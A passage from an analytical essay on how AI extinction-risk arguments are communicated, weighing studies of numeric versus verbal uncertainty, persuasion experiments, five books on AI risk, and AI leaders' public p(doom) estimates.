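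The 2020 experiments used measured facts, and each warning came with a figure. Bostrom was writing about an event that may never happen, and gave no figure for it. People may react differently to uncertainty in forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a later follow-up, describes a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after seeing a single number. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concluded from the 2020 experiments in its *Paper Summary* that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public is "fine". That is a reasonable conclusion about unemployment figures, but nobody has shown that it applies to estimates of the risk of human extinction.

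Forecasters who turn out wrong are a closer comparison. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told 291 people about a volcanologist forecasting whether lava would reach a point 3.5 kilometres away. Depending on the version, the volcanologist called this "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both. The lava then went further. The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, most after using the word alone and least after using the number alone. In a second experiment with floods and forest fires, a range of 10 to 30 per cent protected the expert's credibility as well as a single figure did. The wording had no clear effect on whether people would evacuate or what they would pay for insurance.

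In an earlier paper, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, the same three researchers found the advantage of numbers when something improbable happened but not when something probable failed to happen. Jenkins and Harris (2020), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, think this is because words draw attention either to an event happening or to it not happening. "Unlikely" makes people think about a flood not coming, so they feel misled when it does. On a poster about this work, Jenkins and Harris (2018) describe an experiment with 436 people that also tested what happens when no flood comes. In that case, an expert who had said there was a "good chance" of a flood lost more credibility than one who had called it "not entirely definite", though people had given the two phrases fairly similar percentages beforehand.

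Bostrom's phrases draw attention to the possibility of catastrophe. If he had called it a plausible outcome by 2025, he would now be in the same position as the expert who said "good chance". He set no deadline, so he has no failed forecast to explain. A percentage without a deadline would have been just as safe, so leaving out the probability gave him very little extra protection.

### Trying the arguments on readers

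In September 2016 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had criticised OpenAI's plan for openness, asked his readers to help him find out which essays about AI risk were persuasive. He explained in *AI Persuasion Experiment* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) that he was writing one himself and wanted to know whether somebody had already written a better one.

About three thousand people took part. The last digit of each person's date of birth determined whether they read Tim Urban's essay, a draft of Alexander's own essay, one of two others on AI risk, or an unrelated piece on whether we live in a computer simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern about AI rose by half a point on average on a ten-point scale. Each of the four AI essays raised concern more than the unrelated one did, but the differences among the four were too small to mean much. About two-thirds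 of the effect remained after a month.

Most of these readers already knew the subject fairly well. One of them pointed out that people could guess what the experimenter hoped for and might have changed their answers out of politeness. Even if the answers were sincere, half a point is a modest effect for a long essay. Alexander did not compare essays with and without a probability, so his experiment can't show whether leaving out the probability helps. But the essays differed greatly in length and style, and which one people read seems to have made little difference.

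AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a later poll of about 570 Americans, conducted in four rounds. Each person gave their p(doom), their own estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, before and after reading a short argument. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. People found a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music, about as compelling as the real ones.

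The argument that did worst was that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5 per cent, on extinction. The people in the poll had started with a median estimate of 11 per cent and an average of 24. A reader of the results suggested that they had moved towards the experts' lower figure. The poll was small and informal, but if this guess is right, stating a number can reassure an audience that was already more worried than the author. A modest figure from Bostrom in 2014 might have reassured Musk's followers, even if it did not reassure Musk.

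AI experts are harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts read short texts on AI safety, and their concern rose so slightly that the change could have been due to chance.

A prediction made with near certainty does not necessarily put people off. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unhindered. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or something similarly bad rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent.

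Of the fifteen people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The result is weak evidence about the general public, because the audience had chosen to come to a talk with that title, there was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. But it does show that people can find an uncompromising case persuasive without fully adopting its conclusion.

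The general public may respond better to more immediate concerns than to existential risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They think a slogan like "everyone dies" makes people defend themselves against the thought of death. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing recent incidents, and leaving catastrophe until last. Gates had also put jobs before superintelligence in his reply on Reddit.

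Both projects compared topics rather than ways of expressing probability. Musk, Gates and Altman, who made *Superintelligence* famous, were also not typical members of the public. They were used to thinking about technologies that grow exponentially, and two of them were most interested in extinction.

### Was it safer to recommend?

Leaving out a number does help when many people have to sign the same statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone who put the risk at 2 per cent could sign the same sentence as someone who put it at 50. If the statement had put the risk at 10 per cent, many of the signatories would probably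 have wanted to change it.

Recommending a book doesn't commit a person to everything in it. Gates said in 2023 that he did not agree with all of *Superintelligence*, and nobody seems to have objected. In 2005 he wrote a blurb for Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which is full of exact dates, and that didn't stop him from making fun of the dates eight years later.

Musk and Altman did not need Bostrom's caution either. Musk's remark about nukes and Altman's about the greatest threat to humanity are blunter than anything in Bostrom's chapter on doom. If they had wanted a book that was safe to endorse, they would presumably have kept to its tone. The caution may have mattered more to academics like Brundage, who admired how level-headed the opening chapters were.

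### Five books

If leaving out a probability made a large difference, books with firm numbers should have done noticeably worse.

| Book | Number or date | Publisher | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Human-level AI by 2029, the singularity in 2045 | Viking | Before deep learning |
| Barrat, *Our Final Invention* (2013) | No headline probability | Thomas Dunne Books | A few months before Google bought DeepMind |
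| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Experts' estimates, but not his own | Oxford University Press | A few months after Google bought DeepMind |
| Ord, *The Precipice* (2020) | One in ten from AI within a century | Bloomsbury | The first weeks of the pandemic |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Near certainty, if anyone builds it with present methods | Little, Brown | Nearly three years after ChatGPT |

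Kurzweil's book gave dates for its predictions and was still a best-seller. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which had the least cautious title of the five, was also a best-seller. The actor Stephen Fry and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, both praised it.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the probability of each of the main existential risks and warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent. His example shows that, at least by 2020, an academic could publish such a number in a serious book without looking like a crank, which Bostrom's book had helped to make possible.

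Barrat's book is the most useful comparison. It covered much of the same ground as Bostrom's and came out less than a year earlier, and Musk recommended both in the same week. Barrat did not build his case on a probability either, so the absence of one cannot explain why journalists and bloggers who wanted an authority mostly turned to Bostrom instead. Possible explanations include that Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher published by a university press, that he gave the arguments names other people could use, and that Musk mentioned him first.

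Five books are too few to separate these influences, and a best-seller in 2025 had an audience that hardly existed in 2005. But omitting a probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The omission most likely gave *Superintelligence* a small advantage, by letting people with very different estimates feel they agreed with it. Omitting a date probably helped more, since Musk could recommend the book while expecting danger within ten years, and Gates could recommend it while expecting none for decades. Musk's endorsement and the progress of AI in 2014 mattered more than either omission.

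### Leaders begin to give figures

By 2023 prominent people in AI were publicly giving the kind of probability that Bostrom had kept to himself. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, put the probability of AI turning out catastrophic at 20 per cent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Scher and colleagues quote both. In March 2024 Musk told a conference that he probably agreed with Hinton's estimate of about 10 or 20 per cent. Altman seems to have been more reluctant to give a figure. For his view, Scher and colleagues in 2025 quoted his sentence from ten years earlier, which contains no figure.

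After ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, journalists began asking the heads of AI companies "What's your p(doom)?", which had been a question for online forums. Declining to answer could now look evasive. The leaders could also compare their answers with those of others in the field. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to one question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent and the average was 16. An executive who said 10 per cent was therefore in line with researchers' estimates, which nobody could have been sure of in 2014.

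These figures have some of the same faults as Bostrom's adjectives, although they look more exact. Bengio's "catastrophic" may not mean extinction, and Amodei's phrase could cover a disaster that most people survive. Neither figure, as quoted, comes with a date, and it is not clear whether they describe the risk if companies carry on as they are or the risk after governments have acted to reduce it.

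People who cite the same probability can also disagree about policy. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate as a reason to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down but not to stop, and he still runs one that trains some of the world's most capable models.
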